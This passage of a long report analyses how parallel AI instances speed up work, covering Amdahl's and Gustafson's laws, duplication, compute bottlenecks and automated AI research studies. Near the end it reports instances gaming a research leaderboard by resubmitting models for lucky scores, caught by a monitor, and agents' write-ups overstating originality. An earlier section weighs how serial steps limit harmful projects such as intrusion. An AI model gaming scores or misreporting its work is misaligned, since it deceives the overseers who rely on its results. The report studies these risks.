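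The models also differ. Li and colleagues used models from 2024, while the newest in Kim and colleagues' study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's game-building experiment shows how much cooperation can change between generations. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but both merged few of them. Newer models merged most of theirs, and Sonnet 5 agents did so even when they shared files. Hidden-profile results also improved with newer models, but only Mythos 5 did well.

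Better models don't always make groups more useful. They cooperate better, but a single instance also solves more tasks alone, which leaves the group less to add. A group of strong models is most likely to help on jobs that are still too long or too hard for one instance.

Extra tokens can't explain every gain. In the DeLM experiments on long command-line tasks, two self-organized instances of Claude Opus 5.5 did better than one and cost slightly less, even though a single instance scored far above the 45 percent threshold beyond which Kim and colleagues expect groups to do worse. The arrangement clearly mattered, because an orchestrator with subagents brought no improvement. Kim and colleagues also found that an orchestrator lowered performance on command-line tasks. Their threshold may apply only to short tasks and older models.

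More time, larger tasks and newer models do less to fix shared mistakes. With more tokens, instances can exchange longer messages and read the original files, but they will still tend to have the same blind spots. A large group therefore needs checks that its members can't all get around in the same way. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests the agents can't see, and making sure warnings from honest agents reach the team before then.

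## Serial steps and the limits of parallel work

Adding more instances would eventually stop making a job faster, even if they could communicate with no overhead and no two ever made the same mistake. Some steps need the result of an earlier step, and a thousand instances have to wait for that result just as one does.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes one worker 100 hours. Five of those hours go to serial steps, during which nothing else can happen, and any number of workers can share the other 95. Twenty workers need 5 hours for the serial steps and 4.75 for the rest, so they finish in 9.75 hours, about 10.3 times as fast as one worker. A thousand workers need 5.095 hours, which is about 19.6 times as fast. The job takes more than 5 hours with any number of workers, so the speedup never reaches 20.

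To get the general formula, set the single worker's time to 1 and let f be the share of it that can run in parallel. N workers take 1 − f for the serial steps and f/N for the rest, so the speedup is

S(N) = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/N).

As N grows, f/N shrinks to nothing and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − f). The quantity 1 − f is the serial fraction.

| Parallel share f | Speedup with 20 workers | Speedup with 1,000 workers | Ceiling |
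|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 95% | 10.3 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 91.0 | 100 |

Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, made this argument without an equation. He was defending the single fast processor against proposals to connect many computers. He estimated that 40 percent of the instructions computers executed were "housekeeping", such as managing data, and that a special-purpose machine might cut this share by half but not by two thirds. Since housekeeping seemed to be sequential, he estimated that throughput could reach at most five to seven times the sequential rate. He concluded that effort spent on parallel speed was wasted unless sequential speed improved by nearly as much.

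The formula overestimates how much time teams of AI agents save because it assumes that the parallel work divides evenly and takes no time to coordinate. In *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a team's total time is the time its slowest member takes, plus the time workers spend rediscovering information the orchestrator already has, plus the time needed to make their outputs consistent. If four subtasks take ten minutes each, one agent needs 40 minutes. Four agents working in parallel need ten minutes plus the time for rediscovery and reconciliation, so they finish sooner only if those two add less than 30 minutes.

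SquidAgent makes this comparison before each stage of a job and works in parallel only where the estimated gain is clear. It makes its estimates in tokens because models are bad at predicting how long they will take, and tend to give the time a human engineer would need. Workers start from a copy of the orchestrator's conversation, so they have less to rediscover. The system was on average 2.6 times faster than Claude Code across nine tasks.

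### Gustafson's reply

Two decades after Amdahl, *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported results that seemed to break his law. At Sandia National Laboratories, a machine with 1,024 processors achieved speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on three physics simulations. The simulations had serial fractions of 0.4 to 0.8 percent, for which Amdahl's formula allows speedups of only about 110 to 200.

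The difference was that Gustafson let the jobs grow. People who get a more powerful computer usually run simulations with a finer grid or more time steps, and wait about as long as before. The parallel part of the work grew with the number of processors, while serial parts such as loading the program stayed about the same.

Let s′ be the share of the parallel run that goes to serial steps. If the run takes N workers one unit of time, a single worker would need s′ + N(1 − s′) to do the same job, so the speedup is

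N − (N − 1) · s′.

With a thousand workers and s′ at 5 percent, Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of about 950, compared with 19.6 from Amdahl's. The results differ because the 5 percent refers to a different total in each formula. As *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains, Gustafson defined the serial share relative to the time the parallel machine takes. Five percent of a run with a thousand workers is about 0.005 percent of the time one worker would need for the same job. Putting that smaller figure into Amdahl's formula also gives 950.

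Amdahl's law applies when the job is fixed, such as finding one particular bug before a deadline, while Gustafson's applies when extra workers take on extra work. Anthropic's agents examined 2,849 smart contracts for flaws, and ten times as many agents could probably have examined ten times as many contracts in the same time. Rebuilding software in Agensh falls between the two cases. The program's size was fixed, but no group came close to finishing it, so there was always more work for larger groups to do.

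Gustafson's formula also holds only if the serial part stays the same size as the job grows. That was true of loading a physics simulation, but a larger group of agents usually has more work to merge.

### A test with small teams

Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) propose a version of these laws for AI agents in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, but describe it as a back-of-envelope aid that still needs testing.

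*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's original formula on teams of one to five agents. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. The teams wrote a library of mathematical functions, a set of tools for analyzing sales data, or a program for drawing vector graphics. Each job had 20 subtasks, each a single Python function. Each job also had three versions, which differed in how many subtasks formed a chain where each function needed the one before it.

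| Version | Subtasks in the chain | Independent subtasks | Amdahl limit with five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 18 | 3.6 |
| Mixed | 10 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Highly serial | 16 | 4 | 1.2 |

In the first experiment, a program assigned the subtasks in advance. The typical speedup on highly parallel jobs was 2.19, while the formula's limit is 1.8 for two agents and 3.6 for five. Teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini agents fell short of the limit even on these jobs, but Sonnet 4.6 teams did not fall significantly below it. Mixed jobs gained less. Highly serial jobs gained almost nothing, with teams using 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent, on average, to finish 1.13 times as fast.

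Amdahl's formula is too strict for these jobs. It assumes that the other agents stop during the serial steps, but here a second agent could write independent functions while the first worked through the chain. On a mixed job, two agents could in principle finish twice as fast as one, although the formula caps their speedup at 1.33. The true ceiling on speedup is the total work divided by the longest chain, which is 20/10, or 2, for the mixed jobs and 20/16, or 1.25, for the highly serial ones.

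In the second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks. The median speedup fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical team was slower than a single agent. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Agents overwrote each other's files or started on functions whose dependencies weren't ready. In one run, three Gemini agents claimed the same first subtask. One of them planned to round numbers to two decimal places, and another to three.

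Agents with nothing to do kept sending messages. One Gemini agent offered to "stand by and cheer them on", and a Claude agent sent the same message 13 rounds in a row about being blocked.

Letting agents choose did help when one of them was slow, because the others could take over unfinished work. The median gap between the slowest agent and the average fell from 2.64 to 1.42 seconds per round.

The comparison favours the preassigned teams because the program that divided the work already had the dependencies between subtasks, which an orchestrator would have had to work out. But Mieczkowski and colleagues reran self-organized teams that hit the round limit (91 reruns in all) and excluded those that still failed, which probably makes the self-organized teams look better than they were. The subtasks were also very small, so even a little discussion could take more time than it saved. On much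 longer jobs, self-organized instances in DeLM finished sooner than a single instance.

### Problems that need many steps in order

Amdahl's law assumes a known serial fraction, but a better method for reaching the same goal can change that fraction. Carlini's compiler team was stuck on one giant task until a new test let the instances look for different bugs at the same time. Complexity theorists study how much computation problems require, including which problems have chains of serial steps that no method can shorten.

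*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to illustrate the limits of parallel work. In an easy puzzle, several people could fill in different squares at once. In a hard one, each square depends on others, so the solver has to work through a long chain of deductions. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra people speed up only the stack. The hypothesis is that many important problems in reasoning, decision-making and physical simulation resemble the hard puzzle, and that progress on them requires more steps in sequence.

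The formal definition uses circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates arranged in layers. Gates in one layer work at the same time, and each layer runs only after the one before it. A problem counts as parallel if circuits can solve it for inputs of size n with a number of layers that grows no faster than a power of log n and a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of n. Otherwise it is "inherently serial". Liu and colleagues assume, as most complexity theorists do, that some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions are inherently serial. One of their candidates is predicting the positions of many colliding particles, because each collision changes the ones that follow.

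Extra width can sometimes make up for missing depth, but the width needed may grow exponentially, so Liu and colleagues call such solutions inefficient rather than impossible. They also note that the definition concerns the hardest cases. Most cases in practice may have shortcuts, and an approximate answer may be good enough.

A language model runs a fixed number of layers for each token, so it carries out long serial calculations by writing down intermediate steps. One instance with enough tokens can therefore complete a long chain of steps. Instances that each have too few tokens can't complete it separately, and if each continues from the previous one's results, they are working in sequence rather than in parallel.

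*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where extra attempts don't help. A model is given a shuffled list of links that form two separate paths, and must decide which of two endpoints connects to a given starting point. In a simplified model of reasoning, each step reveals the neighbours of one point. An attempt with fewer steps than about half the length of a path is right exactly half the time, and so is a vote among a million such attempts.

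On another kind of graph, with many junctions, voting can help when attempts are slightly too short, but the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of junctions. Mirtaheri and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tested a small model trained on the task and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. For some lengths, slightly shortening the reasoning in each attempt meant that many more attempts were needed to compensate.

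Instances that communicate can do better than instances that only vote, though not on every task. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) compares tasks in which each agent holds part of the input. One task is to decide whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. A single agent would go through the string digit by digit. With w agents and n digits, each agent can count the ones in its own stretch, and the team can then combine the counts in pairs, which takes roughly n/w + log₂ w steps in total. For 1,024 digits and 32 agents, that is 32 + 5 = 37 steps instead of 1,024.

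Questions like "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" can't be divided this way, because the team has to identify the friend before anyone can look up the boss. Adding agents lets the team hold more facts, but a question with ten such links still needs about ten successive lookups in the worst case. Tests with Llama 3.3 70B roughly matched the theory for both tasks.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also prove that a single agent can reproduce any team's procedure by playing each member in turn, with about the same total work. The proof applies to an idealized model in which the agent's context can hold everything it needs. In that setting, a team can finish faster by dividing the work, but it can't solve anything that a single agent couldn't.

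Experiments on ordinary reasoning questions give mixed results. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* cites work by Aggarwal and Welleck in which, on mathematics problems, longer reasoning did better than voting with the same number of tokens. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar result for long tasks that a model has to carry out step by step. Voting among several short answers from Gemma 3 improved its reliability only slightly, much less than longer reasoning did with the same number of tokens.

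Other studies favour parallel attempts. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) compares them with a method that keeps a model reasoning by telling it to "wait" whenever it is about to stop. With 16,000 tokens, parallel attempts were about 22 percent more accurate on mathematics problems. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), asking ordinary models to improve on their previous answers often brings no benefit, partly because they keep returning to the same answers.

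These findings are easier to reconcile if extra steps help only when they do new work. Aggarwal and Welleck trained their model to reason at different lengths, whereas a model that is simply made to keep writing may repeat itself. So the experiments don't show that a long session is always better than many short ones, even on problems that need several steps.

### Serial steps in dangerous projects

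A harmful project can have serial steps because some reasoning builds on earlier results, some physical processes take a fixed time, and some steps require a person or institution to act. Instances may also have to queue for a single scarce resource. The table compares three kinds of work in general terms.

| Cause of delay | Intrusion into networks | AI research | Laboratory work |
|---|---|---|---|
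| Reasoning that builds on results | What an intruder finds in one system determines the next move | One experiment's result suggests the next | One experiment's result suggests the next |
| Physical processes | Very few | Few, apart from installing hardware | Growth, chemical reactions and measurements |
| People and institutions | Some routes depend on what staff do | Approval for large experiments | Suppliers, technicians and regulators |
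| One scarce resource | A system that allows only a few attempts | Computing power | Instruments, materials and skilled staff |

Computer intrusion has the fewest delays outside the instances' control. Computers respond in a fraction of a second, so the time between steps depends mostly on how fast the model reasons. One intrusion may still involve a long chain of steps. A population of instances can attempt many intrusions at once, as in Gustafson's larger jobs, but each attempt still takes as long as before.

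Training is a serial step in AI research because each update to a model's weights starts from the weights that the previous update produced. More chips can make each update faster or let it use more data, but the updates must still happen in order. Researchers can avoid some of this waiting by running many small experiments at once, if the results also hold for large models.

Laboratory work has the most delays that thinking cannot remove. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives the example of an AI that designs a perfect drug in seconds, though the clinical trials would still take years. Someone who intends harm would face a shorter delay, because they don't need a trial or a regulator's approval. They would still need materials, equipment and time for the physical work.

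### Whether serial steps make a population safe

Liang argues that new insights depend on earlier ones, so adding instances doesn't speed up discovery. Liang concludes that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, couldn't rapidly develop new capabilities, and that people would see warning signs. The argument assumes, however, that insights must come one after another. Repeated attempts helped Moalla and colleagues' models prove open problems in mathematics. The models still had to build each proof step by step, but they could try different ideas in parallel.

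Liang also warns that much harmful work applies existing knowledge, so others have already completed the serial steps behind it. A population that carries out a known kind of cyberattack, for example, doesn't have to repeat the research that produced it. Slow discovery therefore offers little protection against misuse of what people already know.

Amdahl's law also limits only how much parallel instances can speed up a job, not whether they can finish it. If half of a job is serial, a thousand instances are at most twice as fast as one. The serial half is a reason to expect failure only if something stops the project before it is finished, such as a deadline, a repaired flaw or an alert defender, and in that case even a small speedup can matter.

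A faster model can lower the minimum project time set by Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes one instance 100 days: 60 for work that divides freely, 20 for reasoning in which each step depends on the last, and 20 for deliveries and physical processes. A thousand instances would need about 40 days. If a new model reasons ten times as fast, the chain of reasoning takes two days instead of 20, and a thousand instances would need about 22 days in total. Liang similarly argues that a system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could get through a year of dependent research insights in a few days, without any parallel work.

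Amdahl's point about sequential speed applies to parallel instances of a model. Once they have divided up all the work they can, a faster model helps more than another thousand instances. A developer who measures one model's serial reasoning time therefore can't assume that its successor will take as long.

Parallel workers can avoid some of the waiting by preparing for several possible results at once. Suppose an experiment has three possible results, and each requires different preparations for the next step. Three workers could each prepare for one result, then discard the two plans that turn out to be useless. Preparing for every sequence of results takes 81 plans over four steps and 59,049 over ten. Liu and colleagues describe this exponential growth in work. The approach is therefore practical for short chains, or for longer ones where most of the results are easy to guess.

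Parallel work can also shorten delays caused by failure. If an experiment takes a month and works a fifth of the time, a team that runs one at a time needs five months on average to get a success. A team that runs ten independent experiments at once has an 89 percent chance of at least one success in the first month. The second team needs ten times the equipment and materials, though, so a population limited to one laboratory can't use this method just by adding instances.

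Having more instances plan a month-long experiment doesn't shorten it, because more reasoning doesn't make a lab culture grow faster. Orders from suppliers also take time to arrive, and a supplier can refuse to fill one.

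## AI research by many instances

A company that puts a thousand instances to work on AI research won't get a thousand times as much progress. Some will try the same idea at the same time, and others will rediscover what another instance has already found. The economist Charles Jones accounted for this duplication in a 1995 model of economic growth. In it, N people doing research in parallel achieve only as much as N^λ people who never repeat each other's work, where λ lies between 0 and 1.

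| Instances | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 31.6 | 178 |
| 1,000,000 | 31.6 | 1,000 | 31,600 |

A thousand instances are therefore worth about 6 researchers whose work never overlaps if λ is 0.25, 32 if it is 0.5, and 178 if it is 0.75. To double that figure, a company needs 16 times as many instances in the first case, four times as many in the second, and about two and a half times as many in the third.

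Unlike Amdahl's law, this formula has no ceiling. Ho and Whitfill think this makes it misleading for AI, as they explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. It implies that infinitely many researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes, but they would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current quality of software limits how fast it can improve, but Ho and Whitfill note that this version is harder to fit to data.

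### Estimating λ

Economists have trouble measuring λ by itself. A common form of Jones's model, applied to AI, is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · F^λ,

where A is the quality of the software (for instance, how efficiently a model uses its training computation), F is the research effort, and β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. If F grows at a steady rate, A grows λ/β times as fast, so steady growth reveals only the ratio. With λ and β both at 0.5, the equation fits such a history exactly as well as with both at 1. But if research effort suddenly rose a thousandfold, progress would at first become 32 times faster in one case and 1,000 times faster in the other.

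Ho and Whitfill estimate λ/β at about 0.96 using OpenAI's spending on computing power, its staff numbers and the yearly gains in training efficiency since late 2022. When they instead measured effort by counting research papers, their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with very wide uncertainty. Both measures are poor. Paper counts for language models leave out ideas from other fields, such as a design feature of today's models that came largely from computer vision, and data on OpenAI alone leave out what the company learned from academics.

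Even a good estimate of λ for people might not hold for copies of one model. Jones wrote his model for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. A company with enough chips could add a thousand instances in an afternoon. A company hiring a thousand people would probably have to lower its standards, but the thousandth instance is as capable as the first. Instances can also read each other's results within minutes, whereas people often learn of a rival's work only when it is published. These differences would raise λ.

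Identical weights reduce the variety of ideas that instances produce. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had groups of Claude instances look for training methods to correct common faults in other models. For sycophancy, the habit of giving in to a user who is wrong, 98 percent of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Some of this repetition was probably reasonable, because the instances could see which methods had scored well and improve on them. Chen and colleagues also found no link between the variety of ideas in a run and the run's success.

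An experimenter could measure λ for instances by giving the same research problem to groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 of them, with enough chips that none has to wait. The Agensh runs were set up in roughly this way, but their instances rebuilt known programs and were scored by the share of tests passed, which doesn't measure how much research a group has done.

### Whether computing power is the limit

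In practice, instances doing AI research usually have to wait for computing power. AI researchers test ideas by training and running models, so if a thousand instances share the chips that used to serve ten people, each gets a hundredth as much computing power for experiments. Forecasters disagree about how far extra thinking can make up for this shortage.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the dispute using a standard formula from economics:

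Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K the computing power available for research, L the research labour, and α the weight of computing power relative to labour. If ρ is positive, labour and computing power are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If ρ is negative, they are complements, like cooks and ovens, and a fixed stock of chips limits the pace however much labour is added. Many economists instead give the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.

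The table starts from a pace of 1, gives both inputs equal weight and keeps computing power fixed.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Maximum pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10.4 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 31.6 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 266 | none |

These figures leave out duplication, which Whitfill and Wu (2025) include in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by raising the combined effort to the power λ. With ρ at −0.2 and λ at 0.5, a thousand times as much labour makes progress only 3.2 times as fast.

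People who expect a tight limit point out that AI research depends on experiments. Instances can plan experiments better and waste less computing power, but after that, adding more instances won't help. Ideas also get harder to find, so each new one takes more experiments than the last. A post by Epoch AI estimated the limit using a figure from American manufacturing, where σ between labour and capital is estimated at about 0.7. If AI research is similar, ρ is about −0.4, and an unlimited supply of perfect researchers could speed up progress about sixfold.

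Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this suggests that computing power and researchers are substitutes, with σ at 2.58. But the largest models were also growing, so an experiment close to the size of a leading model became more expensive relative to salaries. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

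The two estimates differ greatly, and we can't tell from the data which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing power on research as on training every year. They warn that this could make the estimate for near-frontier experiments badly wrong, because it implies that the number of such experiments never changed.

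The difference matters most if better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. Whitfill and Wu show that when labour and computing power are substitutes, growth becomes explosive if λ/β is above 1. When they are complements, growth becomes explosive only if each improvement makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. In that case, human researchers alone could have made growth explosive, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. Ho and Whitfill consider the case in between, where σ is 1. They estimate that about two thirds of research spending goes on computing power, which in this model cuts the effect of extra labour to a third and puts all their estimates below the threshold for explosive growth.

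Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that the limit is tight. Economists' estimates of ρ come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, so applying them to a thousandfold change is a huge extrapolation. Estimates over longer periods tend to put ρ closer to zero, perhaps because companies find new ways of working that use more of whatever is plentiful. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one.

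Forethought also argues that if software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability. This helps only if small experiments predict what will work in large models, and much of the dispute is about whether they do. Over the past decade, the number of near-frontier experiments that the world's chips could support has fallen, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. Software progress doesn't seem to have slowed, which suggests that researchers can learn a lot from smaller experiments. But total computing power kept growing, so this history can't show what would happen if it stopped growing.

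Forethought settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, partly on its author's judgement that a maximum pace below about 30 seems too low. The author has talked to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour. The resulting forecast is a 10 to 40 percent chance that software improvements alone will multiply effective training computation by at least 100,000 within a year.

Newer evidence has not resolved the disagreement. Chen and colleagues developed their methods in half-hour training runs on models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the best ones still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This gives some support to learning from small experiments, though the leading models are much larger still. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organization logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human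 labour. This figure measures how long agents work, not how much they contribute. METR (2026) explains that estimating AI's share of progress also requires estimates of what human researchers and extra computing power contributed, and that any acceleration shows up only after developers build the improved models.

The researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu disagree with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* traces much of this disagreement to different intuitions about a quantity that nobody can yet measure.

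### Anthropic's automated researchers

Chen and colleagues had groups of instances work on ten faults in AI models, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Public benchmarks already measure these faults, so success was easy to score. For each fault, four instances first surveyed published methods. Then five instances of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until they stopped making progress.

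Each instance proposed a method, described it in a short paper, trained the target model for about half an hour on one GPU and sent it to a separate evaluator. A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction of the possible improvement over the untrained model that it achieved. Scores from three to five benchmarks were combined so that a method that failed to improve on any one of them got a total of zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified. The instances posted their results and code to a shared forum for others to copy and extend, and a leaderboard ranked every method. An instance began each attempt in a fresh session, with only a file of notes on what it had already tried.

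The groups improved on all ten faults, and the top method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the instances had never seen. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to design a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, which Chen and colleagues implemented and scored in the same way. The groups' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the groups took an average of 6.4 hours to pass it. An instance cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

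Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that Claude closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20 percent. The human figure is the average of six people's proposals, and Claude's best method was 20 percent better than the best human proposal. The comparison wasn't fair, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as fair. The Claude instances submitted roughly 150 methods for each alignment failure and kept the best, while the human researchers never saw how their ideas scored and couldn't revise them.

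It is less clear how much working as a group contributed. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a run on sycophancy, so that the five instances could no longer read each other's results, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. Removing the survey of published methods lowered it from 29.4 to 20.7 percent, and removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each condition was run only once, and the two starting figures, 23.3 and 29.4 percent, differ by about as much as the result fell when the forum was removed. The main runs on single faults all used five instances, so they can't show how fifty would have performed.

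The groups also didn't seem to need human direction. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the instances choose their own ideas in 30 others, and both sets did about equally well. Giving five instances five different human ideas, which should have reduced duplication, didn't help either.

Chen and colleagues also tried a task closer to a company's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score on a simulated audit of the ten faults. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, closed 72 percent. The audit covered only those ten faults, so the two versions may differ in ways it did not measure.

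### Research that needs a new idea

Epoch AI tested whether a model could invent a training method as good as a recent human one it had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. The test used one agent per model, not a team. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

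GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. That fell to 15 percent when Owen and Bye accounted for how much the method slowed training and excluded changes beyond the scope of the task. The remaining gain seems to have come from existing techniques. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both write-ups made the results look more original than they were.

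The test later became easier because newer models had probably read the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method. Claude Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but gave up after several experiments went badly. A group of instances could also have dropped the right idea after one of them found it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a broader task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the research questions from each of two unpublished conference papers to a lead agent running Claude Opus 4.8, then had authors from the original papers review the results. The lead agent could delegate work to subagents, so this wasn't strictly a test of one instance, but it didn't test a team of equal researchers sharing findings either. Each run had six days, $3,000 for model usage and separate GPU credits.

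The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments, and their early hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. But the reviewers gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had rejected their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned to spend up to 48 hours comparing three approaches, but settled on the first after five hours and never tried the others. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

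More instances might have corrected part of this. A harness could assign each of the three approaches to a different instance and forbid it to switch, so that an early decision couldn't end the search. But each instance would still have to design an adequate test of its approach, which both agents did badly. A second setup, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the two questions. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, but neither paper was close to being accepted.

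These studies tested different things, so the groups' success and the lone agents' failures don't show that research needs a group. Chen and colleagues' instances could test an idea in half an hour and knew exactly what counted as an improvement. Agents do well on other tasks with these features. Prime Intellect had agents reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model to a set standard, and Kirgis and colleagues list this among the tasks on which agents have beaten human experts. An AI system also made a piece of GPU software run more than 15 percent faster than the best human version. According to *An apple-picking model for AI R&D*, the experts who set that task thought the system's strategy was similar to the best people's, "but executed better".

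### Telling good ideas from bad

Suppose a thousand instances each write a research proposal overnight. Testing each proposal for half an hour on one GPU, as Chen and colleagues did, would take 500 GPU-hours in total, which a company can easily afford. If each needed the 3,000 GPU-hours that Epoch AI allowed, the total would be three million GPU-hours. Somebody would then have to choose which proposals to test, and having a thousand instead of ten would help only if they could pick out the good ones.

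Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how well models make that choice. They showed models pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which one experienced researchers preferred. To get reliable labels, they had the researchers discuss their disagreements before giving final scores, and kept only the judgements the researchers were strongly confident in. This left 92 pairs. An experienced researcher would agree with the labels an estimated 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

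With only 92 pairs, a score can easily be off by ten points either way, so Claude Fable 5 may be barely better than guessing. The labels also record which proposals researchers like, and a proposal they dislike may still work.

A judge that is only slightly better than chance at comparing two proposals is unlikely to find the best one among many. In a knockout tournament of 1,024 proposals, where the judge compares two at a time, the best proposal has to win ten rounds. If the judge is right 60 percent of the time, the best proposal wins the tournament with a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 percent. At 77 percent accuracy the probability is 7 percent, and at 99 percent it is 90 percent. This calculation is a little harsh, since the winner may still be a good proposal. Using more instances as judges would help if their errors were independent, but copies of one model tend to prefer the same things.

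Poor judgement also weakens the case that labour can replace computing power. Forethought expects abundant AI researchers to save computing power by choosing better ideas, designing better experiments and stopping unpromising ones early, all of which require knowing what is promising. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also stopped things early, but the wrong ones. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict an experiment's outcome before anyone runs it. If that worked, each GPU-hour would produce more progress, and adding instances would be worth more.

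In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviewers were more useful than the agents' own decisions. A subagent that saw only the finished paper raised many of the objections the human experts later made and never recommended acceptance. However, it listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. Because both papers deserved rejection, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewer recognized bad work or would have rejected anything.

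Anthropic has a more favourable view of its models' judgement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, the company says people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. This is compatible with the other evidence if those few decisions are the important ones. Anthropic says Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach.

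A large population also makes a noisy score less trustworthy. Suppose 150 useless methods each get a score of zero plus a random error with a standard deviation of two points. The best of them will appear to gain about five points, and the best of 10,000 nearly eight. Instances may exploit this noise deliberately. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts that Chen and colleagues examined, and 26 of those involved resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. Developers can guard against lucky scores by retesting the winning method on new data, as Chen and colleagues did, but this helps only if the score measures what the developers want to improve.

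Much AI safety research has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated researchers could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent intends harm. Developers would then trust a new model when they shouldn't.

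## Network intrusion by many instances

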